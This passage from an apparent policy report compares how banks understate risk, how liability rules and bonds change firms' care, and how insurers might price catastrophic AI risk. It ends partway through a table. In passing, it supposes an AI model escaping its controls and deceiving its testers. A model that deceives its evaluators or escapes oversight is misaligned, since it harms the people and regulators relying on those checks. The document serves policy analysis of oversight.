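Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, asked whether the penalties for exceptions were large enough to make banks improve their models. The steepest penalty adds a third to the capital requirement for trading risk. Banks with the most exceptions were less likely to report moving to more cautious models, the opposite of what we would expect if that penalty worried them.

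In 2013 American regulators changed their rules to capture trading risk better. Sizova found that American banks then understated risk 50% more often, and their reported risk fell by 35%. The Volcker Rule, which limited banks' trading on their own account, may explain some of the fall in reported risk, but not why losses exceeded the banks' risk estimates more often. Sizova also warns that the latest Basel rules halve the extra capital banks must hold after such losses.

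### More gain, less chance of detection

These studies cover different countries and assets and use different methods, but all find more understatement at banks with less capital. Plosser and Santos also found more bias on loans that made up a large part of a bank's portfolio, and Behn and colleagues found more at banks that earned most of their income from lending.

The evidence is less clear on whether banks understated risk more on safe loans or risky ones. Behn and colleagues expected and found the most understatement on safe loans, where a small cut in the risk estimate saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos expected and found more bias on risky loans, where a bank needs a bigger cut to save the same amount. The results don't necessarily conflict, since Behn and colleagues mostly measured percentage differences while Plosser and Santos measured percentage points. But because the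 desire to save capital could explain either pattern, the two patterns add little support for that explanation.

Banks also understated risk more where a supervisor would have had trouble noticing. Plosser and Santos found a stronger link between capital and understated risk for loans to privately held borrowers, which outsiders know little about. In Germany, the bias was weaker for the few companies with a public credit rating, which a supervisor could compare with the bank's own estimate. Mariathasan and Merrouche found that risk weights fell less where the law required stronger outside audits, and more where one supervisor oversaw many banks with internal models.

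Two findings do not fit this pattern. The largest German banks understated default risk less than other banks with approved models. Mariathasan and Merrouche expected risk weights to fall further at banks allowed to estimate more of the inputs, but the weights did not fall further at those banks.

Supervisors could miss errors as large as those in Germany because they approved models one at a time, and a bias is hard to detect in a small portfolio. Suppose a portfolio has 500 loans and the bank predicts that 1.8% will default. If the prediction is accurate, about nine loans will default. If the true rate is 2.6%, about 13 will. But even with an accurate prediction, 13 or more loans would default in roughly one year out of eight, so the supervisor couldn't prove much from that result. Across 50,000 loans, the same error would mean 1,300 defaults instead of 900, a difference that chance could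 not explain.

### Honest disagreement

Banks can assess the same risk differently without any of them trying to save capital. Mariathasan and Merrouche describe several official comparisons that found large differences. Britain's Financial Services Authority asked banks to assess an identical portfolio, and the resulting capital requirements varied widely. The Basel Committee found that modeling choices explained an important part of the variation in risk weights for trading. The European Banking Authority concluded that risk weights varied partly because of real differences between banks and partly because of other factors.

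Banks' risk estimates can vary widely without being biased. If ten honest banks make independent mistakes, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and each bank's errors will roughly cancel out over many loans. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found something close to this at nine large American banks. The banks often disagreed widely about the same syndicated loan, but only a few gave consistently high or low estimates of the chance of default.

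Disagreement among banks about risk can also contain useful information. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues found that lenders disagreed more about larger loans and in larger groups of banks. New loans with more disagreement carried higher interest rates, even after accounting for the borrower's measured risk. Jin and colleagues traced the disagreement to differences in models and private information, as well as to incentives. A regulator that forced every bank to report the same risk estimate would lose some of this information.

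Another finding counts against widespread manipulation. Banks estimate both the chance that a borrower will default and how much they would lose if it did, and Plosser and Santos found no link between the loss estimate and a bank's capital. A weak bank could have saved capital by lowering either estimate. Plosser and Santos suggest that lowering the loss estimate would have been too conspicuous, because a bank would have to cut it from 36% to 12% to save roughly as much capital as it could by cutting the chance of default from 1.5% to 0.5%.

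Honest differences in method don't explain why risk estimates fall when a bank is short of capital, because such differences should be about as common at strong banks as at weak ones. The link with capital is therefore better evidence of bias than disagreement between estimates, and it appears in both lending and trading. The evidence that banks understated risk deliberately is weaker. Behn and colleagues say they are not accusing banks of outright fraud. A loan officer may leave a bad impression of a borrower's management out of the file without ever thinking of it as saving capital.

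The motive makes no difference to depositors, because the bank is short of the same amount of capital either way. But it affects the remedy, since more data would help a bank that made an honest mistake but do little to correct one that prefers a lower risk estimate.

### The output floor

Regulators responded partly by checking models more thoroughly. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review with more than 200 on-site examinations, and it found that banks' modeling choices had contributed to capital requirements that were too low. Behn and colleagues doubt that closer supervision, or even having supervisors write the models, can solve the whole problem, because banks would learn which borrowers' risk the official models understated and lend more to those borrowers.

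The Basel Committee also limited how much a bank can gain from its models. Under the output floor, which it agreed in 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of what the standard rules would give. If the standard rules require capital of 100 and the bank's models give 60, the bank must hold 72.5. Reporting even less risk wouldn't lower that requirement. But a bank that would report 85 if it were honest can still cut its requirement to 72.5 by understating its risk.

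For the safest quarter of German loans, the banks' estimates required capital of 1.9 for every 100 of unsecured lending. The standard rules required 8 for most companies, so a floor at 72.5% of the standard requirement would be 5.8, close to the 6.1 that actual defaults would have required. But the floor applies to a bank's total, so a bank could still understate the risk of these loans if the rest of its portfolio had high enough risk weights. The floor also weakens the reason for using models, because a bank at the floor saves no capital by replacing a risky loan with a safe one if the standard rules treat the two alike.

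The European Union has been phasing in the floor since January 2025. It is 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030. Britain plans to start in January 2027. In the United States, the Federal Reserve proposed in 2023 to go further and stop large banks from using internal models for credit risk and operational risk, but banks opposed the plan and regulators began revising it.

### Looking for the same bias at AI developers

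An AI developer that reports more risk may face a delay or restrictions instead of a capital charge. The delay in the earlier example cost one developer $13 billion, while all the German banks with approved models together saved perhaps €2.4 billion a year.

A bank saves a little more capital each time it lowers a risk estimate, but a developer gains all at once, when its estimate falls below a threshold. Suppose a developer has promised to delay any model that lets more than 20% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task. Reporting 19% instead of 22% saves the whole $13 billion, while reporting 57% instead of 60% saves nothing. If developers behave like banks, they should understate risk mostly when a result is near a threshold, and an unusual number of results should fall just below it.

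Catastrophes are too rare to check a risk estimate against, but an outside evaluator can repeat the same tests on the same AI model. A bank supervisor has no equivalent check, because no one can rerun a year to see how the same company would fare.

Repeated testing would allow a comparison like Plosser and Santos's. Several evaluators would assess each model without seeing the developer's result, and researchers would track how far the developer's figure was from the evaluators' median. Commercial pressure, such as a rival's recent release, would take the place of low capital in the comparison. If the developer reported less risk than the evaluators mainly when it was under such pressure, honest differences in method would be an unlikely explanation. The evaluators would need to be independent of the developer, because if they all depended on it for work, their median could be biased too.

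Researchers could also copy the German comparison by checking whether developers get lower scores on a test once a high score has consequences. They would have to run the old and new versions of the test on the same models, since safeguards might have improved in the meantime.

The choice of method deserves as much attention as the result. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, a developer that tries ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no success, while one that tries 200 times has less than a 2% chance of seeing none. Both can truthfully report what they saw, just as two banks can truthfully report different trading limits. A fair comparison would therefore need the number of attempts, the help the model received and any runs the developer left out.

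The interest rates German banks charged showed what they believed about their borrowers, and a developer's private decisions could similarly show what it believes about its models. If a developer publishes a low estimate of the chance that a model will escape its controls, but pays for unusually strict isolation and buys insurance against an escape, there is reason to doubt the published estimate. This would be weaker evidence than a high interest rate, because a careful company might buy the same protection even if its low estimate were honest. Confidential forecasts by the employees who tested the model would be more direct evidence.

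Near misses, such as the incidents in California's complaint against OpenAI, could take the place of defaults. If developers had to predict how many such incidents would occur before each round of testing, regulators could compare the predictions with the results within months. A developer that consistently predicted ten incidents and had 80 would be hard to trust on rarer events, though a good record on small incidents would not prove that an estimate of catastrophic risk was right.

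The main difficulty is the small number of cases. Behn and colleagues had 237,985 observations of loans with approved models. If five AI developers each released four major models a year, there would be only 20 assessments a year. With honest estimates, about half should fall below the outside evaluators' median, but chance alone would put 14 or more of the 20 below it about 6% of the time. Detecting even a large bias could therefore take several years. Regulators could shorten the wait by requiring developers to keep every test run, including discarded ones, because each assessment would then provide thousands of observations instead of one.

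## Whether firms take more care when more of their own money is exposed

In Shavell's model, a judgment-proof firm takes more care when it has more to lose. The record of bank executives in 2008 is an imperfect test of that prediction, because executives partly choose how many shares to keep, and the most confident ones may keep the most. Changes in the law are better tests because they can raise or lower what a firm stands to lose without changing the rest of its business. Economists have measured the effects of such changes at banks, factories, gas stations and oil wells.

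Exposing more of firms' own money can reduce accidents by making firms more careful or by driving out those that can't afford the new cost. If accidents fall only because the worst firms left, that doesn't show that the others became more careful.

### Bank shareholders who could lose twice

From 1863 to 1935, American regulators made many bank shareholders liable for more than they had invested. Under a rule called double liability, shareholders of a failed bank lost their shares and could also owe depositors up to the shares' face value.

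Suppose the bank with 92 of deposits and 8 of capital has shares with a par value of 8, and its shareholders have double liability. If the gamble fails, the assets are worth 80, which leaves the bank 12 short, and the shareholders must pay 8 of that. If it succeeds, they have 28. Their average outcome is 10, compared with 8 from safe assets. Double liability reduces their expected gain from gambling from 6 to 2, but doesn't remove it.

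Esty (1998), in *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking*, compared banks under stricter and looser liability rules between 1900 and 1915. Banks under stricter rules held a smaller share of risky assets, and their value fluctuated less. They were also less likely to move into risky assets as their net worth fell, which is when gambling at depositors' expense pays best. Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, compared states with and without double liability. He also found that banks took less risk under double liability, although it did not guarantee their stability in times of widespread distress.

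*Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (2018), by contrast, finds that double liability did not make banks less risky before the Great Depression, but did make their deposits less prone to runs. Depositors who could collect from shareholders had less reason to watch the bank, which may have canceled out the shareholders' extra caution. This offset should be smaller for an AI developer because most of its potential victims aren't monitoring it anyway.

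States that chose double liability may also have differed from other states in ways that affected their banks. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) makes a comparison that depends less on such differences. New marital property laws in New England protected some of a banker's household wealth from his creditors, but only if he married after the law passed. The paper uses data from 1867 to 1880 to compare banks whose managers married before these laws with banks whose managers married after them.

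Banks run by the less exposed managers borrowed more relative to their capital and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. They were also slower to recognize losses, which suggests that exposure affected how honestly managers reported risk as well as how much they took. Bankers who married at a later date were probably younger, and younger men may run banks differently. But the effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most, which age alone would not easily explain.

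Greater liability could also have made bankers too cautious to finance useful projects. Koudijs and colleagues checked this using data on about 1,000 manufacturers in the 1870 census. Firms were more likely to use steam power, which required a large upfront investment, in counties with more bank capital. It made no difference whether the bankers managing that capital had married before or after the laws, according to a research brief for the Cato Institute.

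Some bank owners responded to double liability by closing their banks. The economic historian Eugene White, quoted in The Money Illusion's *Eugene White on banking*, writes that owners of national banks frequently closed them voluntarily. An owner who closes a bank while it can still repay its depositors avoids the extra payment owed if it fails, and nobody else loses anything. An AI developer that shuts down can still leave others exposed to losses if people already have copies of its model.

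### German savings banks without their guarantee

Germany's public savings banks lost their government guarantees in 2001 after a lawsuit. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) followed the banks and their borrowers from 1996 to 2006 and compared them with unaffected German banks.

The savings banks stopped lending to their riskiest borrowers. In a 2012 version of the study, the average borrower's Z-score, a measure of financial health based on company accounts, rose by 7.7%, and the average loan shrank by 17.5%. The remaining borrowers paid about 0.46 percentage points more interest, according to an earlier working paper, even though they were safer. The comparison banks showed no such changes. The savings banks stayed in business and lent more cautiously, which is evidence that they took more care rather than leaving the market.

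The guarantee had protected the banks' creditors, so removing it exposed them first. They could then charge risky banks more to borrow. But the savings banks also moved away from debt whose price depends most on risk, which let them avoid part of the new pressure.

Removing a guarantee can also make a bank less careful. In a VoxEU column, Gropp and colleagues explain that a guarantee weakens creditors' scrutiny but also lowers the bank's borrowing costs, which raises the franchise value that its owners want to protect. Germany's Landesbanken, larger public banks that lost their guarantees in the same reform, received lower credit ratings and lost franchise value. They could issue guaranteed bonds for four more years, according to ZEW, a German economic research institute. A bank in that position has less to protect and a last chance to borrow cheaply, so announcing the end of a guarantee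 years ahead can encourage the bank to gamble before the guarantee expires.

### Polluters whose parent companies gained protection

The American law known as Superfund makes companies pay to clean up land they have contaminated. A cleanup costs $43 million on average, which can bankrupt a subsidiary. Before 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when the government could collect from the parent company. In some regions, a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have. In others, it was generally liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests, so parents gained protection in about half the country and little changed in the rest.

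In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2020), Akey and Appel used this difference to study factory pollution from 1994 to 2003. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants that had the same parent, or used the same chemical, but were in different regions. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection put 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others.

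Those plants did not produce measurably more or employ more people, but they made 15% to 17% fewer of the changes to equipment and production processes that reduce pollution. Pollution rose mostly at the subsidiaries least able to pay, where the parent's liability had mattered most. Because Akey and Appel followed the same plants over time, exit can't explain much of this. Their study is the best evidence in any of these industries that firms take more care when more of their own money is exposed.

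The effect is modest, though. Factories still had to obey federal rules on handling hazardous waste, so the study measures only what liability added to regulation. Plants also report their own emissions, and about 85% of the observations showed no ground pollution. Routine waste also differs from a rare disaster, because a plant manager knows how many pounds go to the landfill but not how likely an explosion is.

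### Gas stations that had to buy insurance

In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks to have at least $1 million of coverage for leaks. Gas station owners protested that private insurance was scarce and expensive, and many states responded by creating public funds to pay for cleanups. Owners typically paid into these funds about $100 per tank each year, whether the tank was new or badly corroded, and fuel taxes covered most of the cost.

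Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 the state's tank owners had to buy private insurance. Illinois and Indiana kept their funds. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states:

| State | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1996–2003 | Fall | Share of facilities open in 1990 | Share of facilities open in 2003 |
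|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% | 90% | 34% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% | 88% | 31% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% | 97% | 38% |

Facilities closed at almost the same rate in all three states, so extra closures can't explain Michigan's improvement. Leaks at facilities still open also fell further in Michigan than in Illinois or Indiana. But the stations that closed in Michigan may have been more prone to leaks than those that closed in the other two states, and Yin and colleagues credit the insurers with getting owners to close dangerous tanks as well as replace them.

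The insurers encouraged owners to choose safer tanks through their prices. One charged $185 a year to insure a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An owner buying a new tank would pay up to $3,000 extra for a double-walled one that doesn't corrode, but would save more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value. Under a state fund, the owner would save nothing in premiums.

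Yin and colleagues estimate that Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up. The estimate assumes that, without the policy change, Michigan's leak rate would have fallen by as many leaks per 100 facilities as Illinois's did. Michigan started with more leaks, so it may be fairer to assume the same percentage fall, which would put the number avoided at about 2,000. That is still a large effect, but it comes from one policy change in one state.

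Private insurance could also have encouraged owners to hide leaks, because reporting one raised their premiums by 10% to 20%. Yin and colleagues think this was rare. An owner who concealed a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day, and buyers and inspectors test the soil when a station is sold or closed. No comparable test would reveal a near miss that an AI developer had left out of its records.

Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, add that a regulator can check whether a gas station has insurance more easily than whether it maintains its tanks properly. This argument is strong for tens of thousands of stations but weak for an industry with five leading developers, because a regulator could inspect all five.

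### Texas oil producers and their bonds

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it to prevent leaks. An owner who goes bankrupt leaves an orphan well for the state to plug. In 2001 Texas passed a law that required every producer to post a bond or similar security. Insurers set the price of a bond partly by the company's ability to pay for damage and its safety record, according to the American Economic Association.

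The rule reached each producer when it renewed its yearly license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose when to comply. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this schedule to measure the effects. The smallest producers left in large numbers, and the largest hardly reacted. The table shows the share of each group that left, with each year running from March to February:

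| Producers by size | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002, as the rule took effect | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Most Texas producers were small. A fifth earned less than $27,000 a year, and only a fifth earned more than about $1 million. Larger companies with better environmental records took over wells and produced most of the oil and gas that small producers gave up. Some high-cost production stopped, but it may have been doing more harm than good.

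The number of wells orphaned each month by producers leaving the industry fell from about 16 to about three. Boomhower, in *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, also finds that violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas) fell by about two-thirds per active drilling rig, or by half when he used Louisiana as a comparison.

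It is harder to tell how much of this improvement came from producers taking more care. The violation rate is an average across the producers operating at the time, so it would fall if the worst ones left and the rest behaved as before. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies. The drop in orphan wells probably reflects some change in conduct, since owners who left after the rule took effect abandoned far fewer wells per lease than those who left earlier. But the producers most likely to abandon their wells may have left before they needed a bond.

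Partial security evidently changed behavior in Texas, but operators still abandoned wells, and the bonds were too small to cover the whole cleanup cost. Bonds paid for only a sixth of the state's cleanup costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021), and the state had about 6,000 abandoned wells that it expected to plug for $303 million, or about $50,000 each. Mother Jones (2025) reported that regulators counted more than 10,000 orphan wells by December 2025. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds fell short of the average plugging cost in 11 of 13 states.

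Besides taking care or leaving, producers can sell a well before they have to pay to plug it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that wells earning little money were especially likely to pass to companies with lower revenue. After a sale, a well produced about as much as similar wells but was less likely to be plugged. Their data covered hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023, and about 8% of wells changed operators in a typical year, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Some buyers may run old wells at lower cost, but that would not explain why they plug fewer of them.

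A large AI developer could do something similar by licensing a dangerous model to a company with few assets, or by running risky experiments in a subsidiary. In an interview with Resources, Armitage recommends requiring adequate financial security from the start of a well's life. For AI, that would mean requiring it before training or release, with the obligation passing to anyone who later acquired the model. If a developer published the model's weights, no single owner could be held to that obligation.

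### Exit from an industry with five leading firms

Texas had more than 8,000 producers, so the state lost little when an extra few hundred left. Losing one of five leading AI developers would be a much bigger change. If each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 4.9%. If one leaves and nothing else changes, it falls to 3.9%. It would also fall to 3.9% if all five stayed and each cut its own risk by a fifth, which is close to the improvement in Michigan.

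But the departing company's researchers, customers and models would probably go to its rivals, as the Texas wells did. This helped in Texas because the larger producers had better records, but nobody has shown that the richest AI developers are the most careful. A bond that only the wealthiest could post might drive out a cautious company and leave its business to an overconfident one. An insurer that could judge safety would be less likely to cause this than a rule based only on money.

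Exit could also make the remaining developers more cautious. With fewer rivals to overtake them, they would lose less by delaying a dangerous model. Their franchise value would be safer too, and Keeley thought franchise value had once kept American banks cautious. But a government that depended on three or four developers would find it harder to let one fail, which could undo part of the gain in caution.

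Requiring developers to post security works only if the government is willing to shut down those that can't. When gas stations said they could not afford insurance, state legislatures created funds that relieved them of most of the cost. A trillion-dollar company with government customers would have far more influence than a gas station, and legislators might reduce the amount required rather than close the company. Developers could also move their work to a country with no such rule.

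### Why AI developers might respond differently

In Texas, the firms that reacted most had very little to lose before the law changed, while the largest producers, which could already pay for their wells, barely reacted. Anthropic, with about $250 billion, could likewise pay for a $1 billion accident, so a bond for that amount would probably have little effect. It resembles a small producer only when the possible harm runs to trillions of dollars. A bond covering a sixth of a $2 trillion harm, the share that Texas's bonds covered, would be about $333 billion, more than the company could post in cash.

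Gas station owners also knew they could reduce leaks by buying a better tank, such as one with double walls, and insurers knew by how much because thousands of tanks leak every year. The average cleanup cost $125,000, well within the $1 million of required coverage, so the insurer bore almost the whole loss and had reason to price it carefully. AI developers have no proven safeguard against a model that deceives its testers, and insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to use in calculating a discount for precautions.

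AI developers with more of their own money exposed may also take inexpensive precautions but still be unwilling to delay. A gas station that closes for a week to replace a tank loses only a week's sales, whereas an AI developer that pauses could also lose its lead over rivals.

Even if AI developers responded as strongly as Michigan's tank owners, much of the risk would remain. Cutting the chance of a $2 trillion harm by a quarter, from 1% to 0.75%, would be worth $5 billion to society. But the remaining chance would still be about ten times the best level in the earlier example, where each $1 billion of spending halves the risk.

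### What evidence from AI would settle the question

Anthropic's exposure to damages nearly doubled in the autumn of 2026, when it raised about $118 billion, and it delayed training its next model soon afterward. This is very weak evidence that the greater exposure caused the delay, because the company also went public, faced public criticism and saw the risks of its technology grow at about the same time. There is no similar developer to compare it with that went through those changes without raising the money.

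A law could allow a better comparison if it took effect at different times for different developers, as the Texas rule did, and developers could not choose their dates. Comparing states or countries, as Yin and colleagues did, would be less useful because a developer usually sells the same model in all of them and can't make it safer in only one.

The outcome to measure would be near misses per test run. Suppose a developer had 80 near misses in the year before its exposure rose and 60 in the year after, over the same number of runs. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time. If five developers together went from 400 to 300, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, as long as the near misses were independent of each other. Outside evaluators would have to count the near misses. If a developer reported fewer but evaluators found just as many, the new exposure would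 have made it more secretive without making it more careful.

Smaller companies could provide evidence sooner. Many insurers are excluding AI damage from ordinary business policies, and policies come up for renewal in different months. A business that loses its coverage in March has more of its own money exposed than a similar business covered until September. Researchers could compare how often the two let AI agents act without approval, and how many accidents follow. The comparison would be imperfect because the first business also loses any safety advice its insurer gave, but it would cover thousands of firms instead of five.

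None of these measures would directly show whether developers were preventing catastrophes. To find out, researchers would need to look at precautions that do almost nothing about everyday accidents, such as screening for requests that could help someone make a pathogen, or protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service. If developers with more of their own money exposed spent more on those precautions, even when doing so delayed a release, that would be good evidence that exposure can reduce the largest risks. If they spent more only on preventing accidents that customers notice, the evidence from gas stations and oil wells would not apply to catastrophes.

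## Whether insurers can price and carry the loss, and what a state backstop does

AI developers can't insure against a catastrophe the way Michigan's gas station owners could insure against almost any leak they were likely to have. In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the expertise as well as the money to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The company also said that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026).

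### The market in late 2026

Developers have already run into the limits of their insurance. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's policies did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, less than a third of California's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

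Both companies have reportedly considered using their own funds instead, through a captive insurer. A captive can buy some protection from reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, but the developer pays for any loss the reinsurers don't cover.

Other businesses have more cover than they may realize. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in older policies that don't mention AI. Insurers never charged for this risk, and many now want to exclude it. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced AI exclusions in January 2026, and more than 60 insurance groups have asked regulators to let them use exclusions. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to reject any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover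 over an unfounded allegation that it used AI.

Regulators have approved most of these requests, but insurers with approval may still cover AI losses. AIG, for example, asked for permission but said it had no plans to use the exclusion. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They noted that insurers were already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and expected a separate market for AI insurance to develop.

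That market is small. Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover per customer for errors such as false statements by a chatbot, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sells up to $50 million. Munich Re agrees on a target error rate with the customer and pays if the AI system misses it. Trout and colleagues think that if insurers shared data and standards, large businesses that use AI agents could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030, except against catastrophes.

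### How much insurers could pay

Trout estimates that commercial insurers could assemble at most $20 billion of cover for one developer, nearly 70 times OpenAI's reported cover. No one has offered that amount. The 2026 paper considers whole disasters rather than single developers, and predicts that private insurers will provide limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones.

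Reinsurers worldwide had roughly $750 billion of capital in 2025. All of it would cover 38% of a $2 trillion harm, or less than 5% of a $16 trillion one, and would leave nothing to pay claims for hurricanes and earthquakes, which the same capital backs.

Insurers could still afford more than $20 billion. They have paid over $100 billion for natural disasters in each of several recent years, and are willing to because they have decades of storm records and can spread their business across regions. If they learned to estimate AI risk equally well, they would probably offer more coverage.

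An AI disaster could also shrink insurers' capital just when they needed it. Insurers invest much of their money in shares and bonds, and a disaster that led investors to abandon AI would reduce the value of both. Hurricanes rarely do this much damage to the stock market. Trout and colleagues point out that even an insurer with no AI customers would suffer these investment losses.

### Why the risk is hard to price

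Insurers usually start with past claims when pricing a risk. Losses or claims from just one kind of AI failure, generating false content, have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to $110 million, in a defamation claim against Google. In 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied nine standard tests of insurability to generative AI. CSIS reports that generative AI failed three outright, including the tests for the largest possible loss and for how much the customer knows that the insurer doesn't.

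The technology also changes faster than insurers can learn from claims. Trout and colleagues say the length of task an AI agent can complete by itself doubles about every four months. At that rate, an agent could handle tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy. Useful claims data can take more than a year to reach the people who set prices, and by then few customers still use the systems it covers.

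Insurers can partly make up for this by testing the systems themselves. Trout and colleagues suggest that an insurer could measure how often an agent makes mistakes on realistic tasks and use that rate in place of missing claims. This should work well for frequent errors but much less well for catastrophes, because an insurer that sees an agent pass 1,000 tests can't tell whether its chance of disaster is one in 10,000 or one in a million.

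Ordinary AI accidents may be getting easier to insure. Trout and colleagues estimate that from 2023 to 2025, reported incidents doubled each year while AI use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They warn that the data is too noisy and covers too short a period for strong conclusions. They also think the most serious incidents are becoming more costly.

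Criminals make prediction harder still because, unlike storms, they respond to defenses. An attacker may switch to a weaker target or a different AI model. AI also makes attacks cheaper. According to the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026.

Then there is the danger that many customers will claim at once, since three developers supply more than 80% of the AI models that businesses use. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million. It wants enough money to pay every claim in 999 years out of 1,000, and its investors want 8% a year on the capital they put at risk:

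| How losses occur | Most the insurer must be ready to pay | Premiums it must charge in total |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | about $132 million | about $102 million |
| All together, with a 1% chance | $10 billion | about $830 million |

Expected losses are the same in both cases, but the second group of customers pays eight times as much. Most of their premium goes to investors for keeping almost $10 billion available. The price would be high even if everyone agreed that the chance of disaster was exactly 1%.

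### What happened with terrorism and pandemics

Insurers have covered rare disasters before despite having little data, as they did for American nuclear plants. Terrorism also involves an intelligent adversary. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers generally included it in ordinary commercial property policies at no extra charge.

The September 11 attacks cost insurers about $32 billion. Reinsurers then stopped covering terrorism, and by early 2002 regulators in most states had allowed insurers to exclude it. Chicago's O'Hare airport had been paying $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. After the attacks, insurers offered it only $150 million, for $6.9 million a year. If premiums had covered only expected losses, the old price would have implied a total loss once in 6,000 years, and the new one once in 22 years. No new information about O'Hare could justify so large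 a change. Insurers wanted far more money to accept a risk they had barely considered before the attacks.

After the September 11 attacks, according to Trout and colleagues, the loss of insurance grounded commercial aircraft and stopped major construction projects, because lenders required cover. They estimate that the attacks cost the United States about $150 billion in today's money, including about $56 billion from deaths and property damage. Fear probably caused most of the rest. They worry that insurers could make an AI disaster worse in the same way, by suddenly refusing to cover anything connected with AI.

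In 2002 three firms began selling models of terrorism risk. They simulated bombs and other weapons at thousands of possible targets, and asked former intelligence and security officials how likely attacks were. Engineers could calculate what a truck bomb would do to an office tower, so an insurer could limit how much property it covered near any one landmark. But estimates of how often attacks would happen still relied on opinion. Insurers covering AI also struggle to estimate how often losses will happen, and they can't use distance to limit those losses, because the same AI system runs in many places at once.

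The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, passed in November 2002, required insurers to offer terrorism cover and committed the government to paying most of their losses above a deductible. The share of large American businesses buying the cover rose from about a quarter in 2003 to nearly 60% in 2006, typically for a few percent of the price of their property insurance. But insurers came back only with a government guarantee, and most policies still excluded nuclear, biological and chemical attacks, the ones that most resemble the worst AI scenarios.

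With pandemics, insurers withdrew cover before the disaster. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, they worried about claims from businesses that had to close, and in 2006 the Insurance Services Office introduced a standard exclusion for losses caused by viruses. Businesses could still buy special cover, but few did.

The Wimbledon tennis tournament reportedly paid about $2 million a year for pandemic insurance for 17 years, and collected about $140 million when Covid-19 forced it to cancel in 2020. That premium would cover one such payout every 70 years, which looks reasonable given the pandemics of 1918 and 2020. Wimbledon could not buy the same cover for 2021.

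Investors also took on pandemic risk. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds, priced with the help of a disease model. Buyers of the riskier bonds earned 11.1 percentage points a year above a standard interest rate. In April 2020 the bonds and some related contracts paid out about $196 million for poor countries. The payment came weeks after Covid-19 had spread around the world, because the terms required deaths and the growth rate of cases to reach set levels first.

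Insurers and investors can therefore price a rare disaster without much data. They did so for Wimbledon and the World Bank, and both contracts paid out. But the payouts were small, fixed sums, while Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. Insurers have never offered to cover more than a tiny part of a loss that large.

### The government as insurer of last resort

Several proposals would have the government cover what insurers can't. CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a scheme with three layers. Each developer would carry some private insurance, all developers would share the next part of the loss, and the government would pay the rest. It describes one version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. With a fund of $30 billion, the layers would pay as follows:

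| Harm | Insurers pay | Developers pay together | Government pays | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
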